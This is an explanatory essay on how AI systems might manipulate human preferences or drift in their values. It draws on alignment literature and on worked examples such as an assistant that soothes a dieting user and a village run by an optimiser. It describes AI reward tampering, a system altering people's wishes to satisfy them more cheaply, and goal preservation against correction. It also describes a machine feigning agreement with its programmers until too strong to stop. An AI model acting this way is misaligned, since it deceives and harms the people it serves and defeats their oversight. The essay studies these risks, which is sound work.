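# Value drift and preference manipulation by advanced AI systems

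## What preference manipulation and value drift mean

Preference manipulation by an AI system means changing what people want in a way they could properly object to, often because the change helps the system score well on its objective. Value drift is slower. The values of a person, a society or an AI system change gradually, without anyone deciding that they should. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. But the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore sets aside her original request, soothes her worries and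 supports her usual diet, and Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

Alice's contentment is real, and by the end she endorses what the assistant did, though she might well have been horrified by it when she made the request. The assistant may have failed her even though it did very well on the measure its developers chose.

### The terms

A preference is a disposition to rank one outcome or option above another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that psychologists often use "desire" for a pull towards a single thing and "preference" for a comparison, but the paper's own definition of preference covers both, along with likings that a person never consciously considers. A value is a preference that is relatively lasting and general, and that the person would cite as a reason for what they do, such as caring about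 honesty or family. A patient's concern for their health is a value if it meets these conditions, whereas their taste for fries is just a preference.

Nobody observes preferences directly, so economists infer them from choices and survey researchers ask people about them. But choices also reflect haste and ignorance, and answers shift with the wording of the question. Commercial recommender systems rely mostly on behaviour. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have widely dropped users' ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. Behaviour shapes preferences as well as expressing them, so when a recommender gets better at predicting what its users will do, the improvement alone doesn't show whether it has learned their tastes or their tastes have moved towards its recommendations.

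A preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person preferred it to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A father's wish that his daughter arrive safely is satisfied once she arrives, even if he has not heard. Alice's developers aimed at something closer to the feeling, which is one reason things go wrong so easily in her example. Another reason is that even satisfaction in the strict sense depends on what the person wants, which can change.

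An objective is whatever a system's developers built or trained it to achieve. A reward function expresses an objective in numbers by scoring each outcome or step, and the system is built or trained to maximize that score. Older writing on AI often uses the term "utility function", which comes from economics and means a rule that scores outcomes in much the same way.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "superintelligence" to mean intelligence far greater than the human level. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, rather than wisdom about what to aim for. He argues that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligent version of Alice's assistant would understand her far better and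 could still have the same objective.

### Changing preferences, changing beliefs, tampering with reward

Discussions of AI systems that "change our values" or "drift" conflate four different events. A system may change what people prefer, change only what they believe, tamper with its own reward signal while leaving people unchanged, or drift in its own values. Only the change in what people prefer can be preference manipulation, and drift across a whole society is its slow form. The other three matter mostly as causes of it or as related problems.

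Franklin and colleagues distinguish mental states that describe the world, such as beliefs, from those that aim to bring something about in it, such as preferences. Suppose a driver wants the fastest way home and takes another road because a navigation app reports that the bridge is closed. The driver's beliefs have changed, but what the driver wants has not. If months of suggested detours leave the driver fond of scenic roads and indifferent to arriving late, the driver's preferences have changed.

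The distinction between changed beliefs and changed values matters because a change in belief leaves a standard for judging the new preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* observes that learning new facts changes what people find useful as a means to their ends, and that an assistant can handle this by aiming at what the person would prefer if better informed. This approach fails when the values themselves have changed through drift, choice or personal transformation, because the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones and more facts will not decide between them.

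Alice's story is ambiguous on this point. If the assistant soothed her by telling her that fried food is harmless, it deceived her, and the truth might bring her old preference back. If she knew all the facts and the assistant led her to care less about her health twenty years from now, no correction would bring it back. Developers would have trouble telling from her feedback which had happened. Carroll and colleagues note that methods for learning what people want also pick up their beliefs, biases, moods and appetites. For example, someone who turns down a second breakfast because they are full still likes breakfast. They think that changes in belief should generally not count as changes in what a person wants, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two. Even a partial separation requires a judgement about the right standard, for instance that a system should be scored by how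 its actions would look to a person with correct beliefs.

An AI system can tamper with its reward without changing any person. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its objective is to maximise the number in the register, it doesn't need to play chess, because a small subprogram can increase the number. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and ignored food. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* adds that a system might corrupt the data feeding its reward function rather than the function itself. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues describe a milder variant, in which an agent that values fluffy bunnies finds it easier to simulate them than to look after real ones.

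Reward tampering and preference manipulation overlap when the reward comes from a person. If the assistant's score is Alice's rating, Alice is in effect the register. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a fix for one may not fix the other. Omohundro advises defining the chess robot's objective as winning games in the world, rather than as a high value in the register. This works for chess but helps much less when the objective is to satisfy Alice's preferences, because Alice is part of the world. A system with that objective could leave its reward signal untouched and achieve exactly what its developers specified by changing her preferences.

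### Drift in an AI's own values

An AI system's own values can also change. Herd and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen in a system that learns. In motivation drift, the preferences themselves change, as when a person comes to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the goal keeps its wording but the agent's understanding of the words changes, as when a person decides that cows are pets too and so deserve the protection pets get. Representation drift can lead to manipulation. An agent might begin by making people happy in conventional ways and conclude, as its understanding of happiness develops, that forcing heroin on them would make them happier.

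A well-known argument holds that capable systems would resist such changes. An agent deciding whether to replace its final goal can compare the options only by the goal it has now. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of a machine that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. It would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would probably keep the paperclip goal. Omohundro makes the same point with an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, its future self would work against its current goal, so it has reason to protect its utility function. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, built the idea into the design of a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including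 its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is better by its current utility function.

Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. He is also wary of Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a felt urge. The argument requires only that an agent have a practical reason to preserve its final goals. People file tax returns for this kind of reason, because not filing would get in the way of other things.

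For anyone hoping to build a benign AI it is an encouraging argument. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence (2014)* describes it as a cornerstone of the hope that a friendly system, while improving itself, would try its best to stay friendly. How far it holds is another matter. Omohundro allows three exceptions:

- a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, and so rewards changing them;
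- a utility function so costly to store that deleting rarely used parts pays;
- a conflict in which visibly adopting a taste for revenge would deter an attacker.

Miller and colleagues describe how conflict with others can give an agent reason to change its goals. If others can inspect its goals, the agent cannot keep the old ones and just act as if they had changed. A villain with a brain scanner and a gun can demand a real change, and complying can then be the best way to serve the old goals. Under intense enough competition, they argue, such agents might give up nearly all of their original goals.

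The argument also assumes a particular kind of agent. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised it and found self-modification harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Many learning systems do not work like that. Some learn which actions were rewarded in the past without predicting what will happen next, so the argument does not apply to them. Herd and colleagues illustrate the difference with an implant that brings permanent ecstasy with no side effects. A person who asks whether their present goals would be achieved refuses it, while a person who adds up future pleasure accepts. How well the agent optimises also matters. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that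 optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially through self-modification, while one that only lacks knowledge does not.

Today's language-model agents drift in a more ordinary way. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes (2026)* treats goal drift as a failure that researchers now routinely measure. It distinguishes cases where the goal has dropped out of the text the agent is working from and cases where the goal is still there but the agent has lost track of which object it is about. *The Horizon Gap (2026)* separates goal drift from falling accuracy and identifies one cause as software that compresses an agent's earlier context to save room, which can silently erase material. An agent that loses its instructions this way has not deliberately chosen a new goal, so an argument about what agents would choose offers little protection.

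Errors can also arise when an AI designs a more capable AI, which then designs another, because the first system's values must be passed on correctly at every step. Goal preservation gives each system a reason to pass on its values, but it may lack the skill to do so. In an emergency, a well-meaning system might also rush to build a stronger successor before getting its values right.

All this concerns the machine's values, whereas manipulation concerns people's, and either can change without the other. Alice's assistant pursues her satisfaction from beginning to end, and a more capable version that preserved this objective perfectly would pursue it more effectively. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. If the goal-preservation argument is right, human values are therefore more likely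 to change than the machine's.

Much of that movement is legitimate. People change by learning, reflecting and deciding to, so a separate test is needed to identify manipulation. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* calls preference change natural and is concerned with large or rapid shifts driven mainly by a system, especially ones that leave the person worse off. It proposes one limit on how fast a system may shift someone's preferences and another on how far it may shift them in total. Both are needed because a slow change can stay within the first limit at every step and still become large. Across a society, the steps can be even smaller. Suppose millions of assistants each make ordering a meal slightly more appealing than cooking one, and a generation later hardly anyone cares about cooking. No single user would have a complaint like that of the Alice who asked for help.

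### Two ways to give an AI human values

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) discusses the proposal to program an AI "to want what we want" before it improves itself beyond human control. The phrase covers two designs. Developers could have the system value the fulfilment of whatever people value, so that people's values determine its goal. Or they could have it value the same things people value, such as health, knowledge and peace, each for its own sake.

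An AI system can be designed to pursue whatever people value instead of a fixed list of values. Nobody has to write the list, and the system adapts when people change their minds for good reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's formula, which Franklin and colleagues quote, takes this approach by making the machine's objective to maximise "the realization of human preferences". Franklin and colleagues call any such attempt futile unless it accounts for AI's ability to change those preferences. Such a system might fulfil people's values by replacing them with values that are easier to fulfil.

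A system that valued Alice's health directly would gain nothing by soothing her. But its designers would have to define health and decide what else matters and how much. Muehlhauser and Helm argue, drawing on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics, that human values are complex and hard to specify. The system would also go on promoting health if Alice decided, after careful thought, that she would rather have a shorter life with richer food. Goal preservation would then work against the designers, because the system would also preserve any mistakes in its goals. A machine that valued knowledge for its own sake might compete with human scientists for the resources needed to acquire it.

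The direct design removes one motive for changing people's preferences, which is to make them easier to satisfy, but it can leave others in place. For example, a system that cares about Alice's health but not about how she acquires her tastes might find that the surest way to protect her health is to make her love vegetables.

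## The argument that a superintelligence would change our values to satisfy them

The worry first appeared in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal for building an AI that would benefit people. It includes comic dialogues between a programmer and a machine whose goals he has specified badly. In the first, he tells the machine to love its mummy and daddy, and it sets about turning the universe into copies of him. It refuses to let him correct the goal because that would lead to fewer copies. In the second, he has added a higher goal, which the machine takes to be his satisfaction with its goals. It accepts the correction at once, but offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction, then to convert whole galaxies into brain matter that is satisfied with it.

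The programmer protests that the things he is satisfied with matter, not his satisfaction itself, and that altering those things defeats the purpose. The machine replies that it can see why he dislikes the plan, but that he will soon be completely satisfied with it too, "so why worry?"

That exchange contains much of the later debate. The machine understands the programmer's objection and can change it, just as it can change other things about the programmer.

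### From a joke to an argument

Preference utilitarianism holds that people should act so as to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. In 2007 a member of Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians, asked whether, if the aim is to make preferences and the universe coincide, it wouldn't be much easier to change the preferences. The question didn't mention AI, but Wei Dai quotes it in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) and applies it to a superintelligence that adds up how well a history of the world satisfies everyone who lives in it. Such a system might persuade people to be happier with the universe as it is, or it might kill everyone now alive and replace them with new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

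Chalmers raised the problem in an academic journal the same year, in one sentence. He was asking what values designers should give an AI that is not modelled on a human brain. If it values the fulfilment of whatever people value, he warns, designers must make sure it doesn't achieve this "by changing our values". If it instead values the same things that people do, they might end up competing with it for them.

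Chalmers doesn't argue that a machine would take the first route, or say how likely it is, but he makes a more general point that helps explain the worry. If a powerful system is merely neutral about something people value, they can't expect that thing to last. A system that valued scientific progress and was neutral on human existence would probably not keep humans around in the long run. By the same reasoning, a system that valued fulfilling human values, but was neutral on which values those were, would have no reason to keep the present ones.

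Muehlhauser and Helm supplied the missing argument two years later. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. It will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, throughout the universe and for ever. They then consider what a machine with the same power and literalness might do under several moral theories. If told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone, and if told to maximise pleasure, it might restructure human brains so that people get the greatest possible pleasure from lying still.

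They argue that a machine with the goal of satisfying desires could probably score higher by rewiring people to be fully satisfied "while lying quietly on the ground" than by building and running a utopia for the preferences people have now. They mean satisfaction in the strict sense, so the rewired people would not be deluded. They would want to lie on the ground and would be doing so.

Proponents give two reasons why changing people's preferences would satisfy them better than a utopia would. First, a single person's preferences are often incoherent. Suppose a woman prefers the city to a village, a village to the coast, and the coast to the city. Wherever the superintelligence houses her, she would rather live somewhere else, so it can satisfy her only by slightly changing her ranking. Second, people's preferences conflict. If two sisters each want to be the sole owner of their late mother's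 house, satisfying one thwarts the other. The superintelligence might therefore do better by first giving everyone compatible desires.

Neither reason depends on rewiring taking few resources. A machine with more resources could build a grander utopia, but it still couldn't give both sisters sole ownership of the house. However, the two reasons support much smaller changes than the picture of humanity lying on the ground suggests. The machine has to reverse only one comparison to make the woman's ranking coherent, and change only one sister's mind about one house to end the quarrel. The conclusion that it would replace everything people want requires a further premise, that simple desires take fewer resources to satisfy than complicated ones.

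Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the problem as one kind of "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves exactly what its goal specifies, but in a way its programmers would have rejected. The philosopher John Danaher describes the best-known example in a summary for the technology-ethics institute IEET. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The programmers then forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, compares the idea to King Midas and to stories about genies, and cites the 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as an early example involving AI.

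Freezing people's faces into grins doesn't change their preferences, and someone with electrodes in their brain might still want them removed. But the way the patches fail in Bostrom's examples also applies to preference change. Each time the programmers rule out one shortcut, the system takes another, because people don't forbid options that never occur to them.

### The premises, worked through in a village

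Together these texts yield an argument with four premises.

1. The system's goal scores outcomes by the preferences people will have after it has acted.
2. The system can alter those preferences.
3. Altering them costs less than meeting them.
4. Nothing else in the goal counts against altering them.
5. Therefore the system does best by altering them, and it will.

An invented example shows how much each premise contributes. A system runs a village of 100 people on a budget of 1,000 units, and its goal is the villagers' total satisfaction at the end of the year. Each villager's satisfaction starts at 4 points, rises by 3 if the river is the way they like it, and rises by another 3 if they have a good house. Fifty villagers are anglers who want the river to run free, and the other fifty are boaters who want a dam and a lake. At present the river runs free and all the houses are bad. A good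 house costs 10 units. For 2 units, the system can make a villager delighted with the village as it is.

| What the system does | Cost | Each angler | Each boater | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 | 4 | 550 |
| Builds everyone a good house | 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 850 |
| Makes everyone delighted with the village as it is | 200 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Altering the villagers would take fewer resources than changing their surroundings, and it would satisfy them more. Building a dam would only swap the anglers' scores with the boaters'. The roofs would still leak in the altered village, but nobody would be lying or mistaken in calling it perfect.

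### Scoring by future preferences

If the system instead has to score the result by the preferences the villagers held at the start of the year, altering those preferences scores 550, because the village still has bad houses and a free river. Building houses scores 850, so the system builds houses. The argument therefore fails without its first premise, which designers could in principle reject when they write the goal.

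A system tied to people's old preferences would go on serving them even after people had changed their minds for good reasons. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine that the ancient Greeks had built the first superintelligence and given it their own values as its final goal. Most people today would regard the result as a tragedy, if only because of slavery, and people today are presumably far from perfect too. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggest aiming instead at what people would value if they were wiser and better informed.

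Wei Dai raises a more technical difficulty with a goal that counts only the preferences of people alive whenever the system makes a decision. This goal changes as people are born and die. A system able to rewrite itself would freeze the list of people who count, because that best serves its present goal, and would then shape the whole future around the preferences of whoever happened to be alive that day. One reader of *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* replied that only a badly programmed system would do this, because "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. The reader has a point, but designers must then specify which moment's preferences count, because the phrase "satisfy people's preferences" leaves that open.

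Designers can also adopt the first premise without noticing. Any system that learns from what people say after using it learns from people it has already affected. The developers of Alice's assistant measured her satisfaction after the conversations, which let her later self overrule the Alice who had asked for help with her diet, though they never decided that it should.

### Whether it could, and whether it would be cheaper

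The second premise is hard to deny if a superintelligence can use surgery and advanced drugs, since much cruder means already change what people want. In the discussion under Wei Dai's essay, one reader describes a friend who had been addicted to heroin. The friend knew that he was failing out of school and slowly wasting away, but he didn't care as long as there was more heroin. He stopped only after he ran out of money and nearly died, his mother intervened, and he received medication and spent time in an institution. The case shows that a drug can overturn someone's priorities without changing what they know. It also shows that the change can wear off or meet resistance from other people, so maintaining it may take effort.

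It is less clear whether words alone would be enough. Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence confined to a computer could study human psychology and work out what to say to make people let it out. But persuading someone to do that once is much easier than giving them new and lasting values. Another reader of Wei Dai's essay thought that persuasion probably has strong limits, and added that being talked into enjoying life as you find it would be no disaster, since wise people have long advised it. The reply was that if persuasion has limits, the AI would modify people physically instead. That is a fair reply if the AI has unlimited access to human bodies, but not if it can only send messages.

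The third premise, about cost, needs some revision. In the village, altering a boater adds 6 points and building a house adds 3, so altering boaters is the better use of the budget as long as it costs less than 20 units each, twice the price of a house. If the budget were unlimited, the system would alter the boaters at any cost. Once every villager had a good house, the total would be 850, the boaters would still have no lake, and only changing what they want could raise the total further. Where preferences conflict, then, the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of resources, and greater wealth makes alteration more likely.

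Where preferences are compatible, wealth has the opposite effect. If the villagers had no quarrel over the river, a system with 1,000 units could bring everyone to 10 points by building houses. Altering people would get the same score, so a system that optimized only for the score would be indifferent between the two. The same happens in the quarrelling village if the budget rises to 1,100 units. The system could then turn the boaters into anglers for 100 and build everyone a house with the rest, which also gives 1,000 points. This village is much better than the one with leaking roofs, but the goal as written scores them equally.

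The figure of 2 units also leaves out the large risk that the villagers will discover that the machine is rewriting their wishes and unplug it. A system weak enough to be unplugged would have to account for that risk, and might do better by building houses. This is why the argument is usually about superintelligence. It also suggests that good behaviour from a weaker system would be poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same goal would behave.

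### Would it know that people object, and would it care?

The fourth premise has attracted the most argument. A natural objection to these stories is that a machine able to rewire a brain would also know that nobody meant it to. Bostrom agrees that it would know, but says, in a passage quoted by Danaher, that the AI's final goal is to make people happy, "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code". It would use its knowledge of their intentions only as a means, for example to pretend to share them until it was too strong for anyone to stop. Danaher notes that if we accept that the machine would behave well for as long as it was being watched, hardly any observation of good behaviour could count against the theory.

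Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects this whole class of scenarios as logically incoherent. His title refers to a 2012 remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus, which appears in the online discussion *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, that a computer programmed to maximise pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Loosemore argues that a machine can't understand people well enough to do this and still keep drugging them in the name of their happiness while they beg it to stop. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies that an AI can doubt its beliefs, including its logical ones, without treating its goal as something that could be mistaken. If its instruction is to make human brain chemistry resemble a certain recorded state as closely as possible, the patients' protests give it information about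 the patients but no evidence that the instruction is wrong, because nothing in the system compares the instruction with anything else.

The reply defeats the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that anyone has to build such a system. Loosemore's better argument, which Danaher also reports, is that the scenarios assume a style of AI that developers need not adopt. Yudkowsky goes on to propose a different style in his dialogues, in which the machine treats its goals as hypotheses about what its programmers mean and treats what they say as evidence. The machine in the third dialogue works this way and agrees to be corrected, but only after it has transformed the American Midwest. The fourth machine has also learned that asking takes ten seconds and that destroying the Midwest by mistake would be worse. It asks the programmer whether he really wants a universe full of copies of himself,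 and he says no.

This would make a system care what people meant, but Yudkowsky warns that it is easy to build one that only appears to. Unless the designers are very careful, the "hypotheses" become stand-ins for whatever signals can adjust them. If the machine's real standard is what the programmer says, it can meet that standard just as well by inducing the programmer to say something convenient, whether or not the programmer means it. This is the same problem as in the second dialogue.

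Part of the older argument is out of date. Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. The definition would almost certainly leave something out, and a machine that followed it literally would exploit the gap. Nobody builds today's language models this way. They learn the word "happiness" from human writing, along with a good sense of what people would find horrifying, and can readily explain why a paralysed face is not what anyone wanted. A member of the *Superintelligence* reading group raised a related objection early on. Suppose an AI is told to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. If it can't understand the second half of that instruction, there is no reason to think it can understand the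 first.

That is a good argument against a machine that reads instructions selectively. It is weaker when the goal came from training on ratings, because then there is no written instruction to misread. It also doesn't answer Bostrom's claim, which already grants that the machine understands what we meant. Language models have made it much easier to build a system that knows people object to being altered, but making the system respect that objection is a separate task.

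### When the objection is itself a preference

Most people would strongly object to a machine rewriting what they want. This objection is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, and an AI with the goal of satisfying people's preferences ought to count it. A participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's essay remarks that there are far more books on resisting short-term temptation than on becoming content with being fat or poor. This suggests that people do want to change their preferences, but mostly in ways that help them in the long run, not simply towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

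Suppose each villager would lose 6 points from knowing that the system had altered them. Altering everyone would then give 4 points each, or 400 in total, which is worse than doing nothing. Because of this meta-preference, the system builds houses instead.

But suppose the system can also remove the objection by using one more unit per villager. The whole operation then takes 300 units, and the total returns to 1,000. These figures illustrate the machine's reply to Yudkowsky's programmer. As long as the goal counts the meta-preferences people will have after the change, an objection to being altered only increases the number of units the system needs.

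If the system adds up satisfaction day by day, a villager's initial protest may barely affect the total. A villager who spends a week at zero, bitterly protesting, and then forty years at 10 loses 70 points out of roughly 146,000.

Designers could make the objection count for more in two ways. They could have the system score changes to people's values by the meta-preferences those people held beforehand, which means giving up the first premise for this one kind of preference. Or they could put a prohibition into the goal that applies regardless of how satisfied anyone turns out to be. Yudkowsky took the second option. In his design, the idea that goals should satisfy people is only a guide for working out what the goals are, and can't override goals the system already has. One of these is respect for people's consent, which can rule out modifying a programmer's brain without permission.

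Either would defeat the fourth premise, but both are hard to specify. A ban on changing people's preferences without their consent would have to define which kinds of influence it prohibits. It would be too broad if it covered a doctor's warning or a good novel. If it covered only surgery and drugs, it would leave out persuasion, which a system could also use to obtain consent.

### Whether intelligence would bring better values

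This argument assumes that a system keeps whatever goal its designers gave it, however intelligent it becomes. Chalmers traces the assumption to David Hume, who held that a being could have any values at all, however rational it was. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, then an intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers calls "a morality explosion along with it". A superintelligence might then refuse on moral grounds to change people's values.

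Chalmers sees several ways this argument could fail. Intelligence and rationality may not always occur together. Kant's notion of rationality may already include morality, in which case a machine could be superb at science and planning without being rational in Kant's sense. Or intelligence may shape values without making them more moral. Chalmers sympathizes more with Hume, though he says he can't be certain. He also observes that most discussions of AI assume goals are separate from reasoning, and that it isn't obvious that every AI will work this way, or that humans do.

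Muehlhauser and Bostrom are more dismissive, calling the supposed link between intelligence and morality "sheer anthropomorphism". They repeat Bostrom's point that skill at planning can serve any goal, and add that the link fails even in humans, since many clever people are immoral and many decent people aren't clever. The point about planning is a good argument against anyone who expects morality to come automatically with planning ability. The human examples do little to weaken Kant's claim, which was about fully rational beings, because a clever but immoral person might not be fully rational.

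Present values might not be safe even if Kant was right that rationality constrains values. Chalmers notes that, in that case, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational, and designers would find later systems harder to constrain. Such a system might well reject some of its users' values too. A machine with excellent morals could conclude, for example, that people should lose their taste for revenge. It would then change people's preferences because it judged them bad, not because others were easier to satisfy. Some people might welcome that. But anyone who hopes that superior morality will stop a machine from altering us has to assume that it includes a strong respect for people's right to keep their faults.

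### Does it take an unlimited maximiser?

To get from the four premises to the conclusion, the argument also assumes that the system looks for the highest-scoring option and takes it. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the reinforcement learners of their day, which were designed only to maximize expected reward, and describe a future system with a utility function over states of the world. Bill Hibbard formalized a version of the problem for learning agents in the same year.

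As a member of the reading group objected, citing the economist Herbert Simon, people "satisfice" rather than maximise: they take an option that is good enough and move on to the next problem. Another member replied that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Perhaps they could, but that is no reason to expect that anyone will build a maximiser.

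Bostrom doubts that modest targets would help much. An agent told to make a million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to keep making and counting them. Even if its designers let it stop at 95 per cent confidence, it may not reach that level in a way they would find sensible. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of this, because it is hard to say which far-fetched possibilities become likely once a machine is advanced enough.

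The village example suggests that Bostrom is half right. A limited target makes the outcome less extreme, but it doesn't remove the incentive to alter people. A system that stops at 800 points can reach that target by building 84 houses for 840 units or by altering 42 boaters for 84 units. If it favors the cheaper plan, it will still alter people, but 42 of them instead of 100. If it doesn't try to save money, it might just as well build the houses.

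The argument assumes that developers will build a system that pursues long-term goals of its own and optimises for them extremely hard. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that even small flaws matter in such a system, but says developers don't need to build one. They can aim for systems that follow instructions safely. He thinks this leaves much more room for error, because a system can have slightly odd values and still do what it is told and stop when asked.

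Today's assistants are closer to Carlsmith's description than to the Golem Genie, because developers train them to carry out requests rather than giving them a formula for ranking entire futures of the universe. The full argument, in which all of humanity is rewired, therefore doesn't describe them, but a smaller version might. For that version to apply, the system must be trained on a score that depends on how people react after it has acted on them, and changing a person must sometimes be easier than helping them. The system doesn't need a plan, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has scored well, whether or not the system ever represented the person's preferences as something to change. Alice's assistant learned to soothe her without any larger plan, because soothing her raised its score.

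Having an AI follow instructions doesn't entirely rule out its changing people's values to satisfy them either, because instructions express what people want at the time. An assistant scored on completing its users' tasks will score higher if those users ask for easier things.

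## How the incentive arises in agents that learn what people want

The village system scored satisfaction by a written rule. Developers could instead have a machine learn what each person values. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard analyzed such an agent mathematically and found that it still had the incentive to influence people.

His design has two stages. The first system only observes, while many simpler agents talk with people on its behalf. It builds a model of the world that includes a simulated version of each person. The second system acts, using the model to predict the results of its actions. To score a possible future, it asks the simulated people in that future to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1 and averages their answers.

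Write z₀ for the world when the second system starts and z′ for a possible future. A person's life in that future is h(z′), and the person's values in that future are a utility function u(z′). The person then contributes the score

u(z′) ( h(z′) )

The future appears twice, once in the life and once in the judge of that life. A system can raise the score by improving the life or by changing the judge, and Hibbard concludes that it would be motivated to modify people's utility functions so that they are easier to maximise. His remedy alters one symbol:

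u(z₀) ( h(z′) )

Now the person as they were at the start judges the life they would lead later. With some invented ratings, Alice's case looks like this:

| What the assistant does | Rating by Alice as she becomes | Rating by Alice as she was |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her eat well | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Soothes her | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An assistant that uses the original formula soothes her, and one that uses the corrected formula helps her eat well.

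The corrected rating is harder to compute because the original Alice has to judge a life she has never led, whereas the later Alice only has to report on the life she is leading. Hibbard has the simulated Alice explore an interactive rendering of the future, by sight and sound, before she rates it. He admits that this is not the same as living that life.

Wei Dai described a loophole in which a system creates new people who are easier to satisfy. To close it, Hibbard has the designers list everyone alive when the system starts, and only those people's ratings count. He also weights the ratings so that raising a low one adds more to the total than raising a high one.

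Both the judges and the list go out of date. Hibbard therefore thinks the system should periodically relearn people's values and redefine its utility function to match, but he isn't sure this is safe. The proofs that an agent wouldn't change its utility function treat the change as an action, which the agent evaluates by its current function. Under Hibbard's proposal, the change would happen on schedule, however badly it scored. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) kept the remedy, in the form of a utility function that scores outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. He still listed AI systems that adapt to an evolving humanity as an issue to discuss.

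### Why uncertainty about the goal is not enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Researchers study this idea through assistance games, in which a person and a machine are both scored on how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are.

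*Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Wolchover, 2020) describes one of these games, which involves an off switch. A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, so booking it outright is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet and let her switch it off if she doesn't want the room. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will say yes 60 per cent of the time and gain 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. Russell and his collaborators proved that, in general, Robbie will prefer to let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain what she would do.

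The calculation assumes that the room has a fixed value to Harriet, which Robbie doesn't know and can't change. Suppose Robbie could spend the previous evening showing her pictures of marble bathrooms, until she would be miserable anywhere cheaper and the room was certain to be worth 60 to her. If Robbie's objective counts the preferences she ends up with, showing her the pictures is worth 60, while asking her honestly is worth 18. Robbie could still ask for permission afterwards, and Harriet would gladly give it.

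According to Wolchover, Russell names preference change as one of two major challenges for his approach. The other is that people behave too irrationally for a machine to reconstruct what they want. In slides for a 2020 talk, Russell equates maximising clicks on social media with "modifying people to be more predictable", and adds that the better the AI is, the worse the outcome. He suggests that machines could learn our meta-preferences about which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. As in the village, the machine would have to use the meta-preferences people held before it influenced them.

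Learning what people want also gives a system the means to manipulate them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) points out that a system which learns people's preferences also learns a good deal about how they will react, and so how to influence them. The paper simulates a recommender that picks one video a day from a thousand and scores a point if the viewer watches to the end. Each video had five features that viewers might enjoy and five, such as cliffhangers, that might exploit their weaknesses. A recommender that knew everything about its viewers got them to finish about 77 per cent of the videos, but left them worse off, at −2.4 on a scale where spending the time on something else scores 0. When the recommender always chose the video the viewer would most enjoy, viewers finished only 46 per cent but scored about +3.

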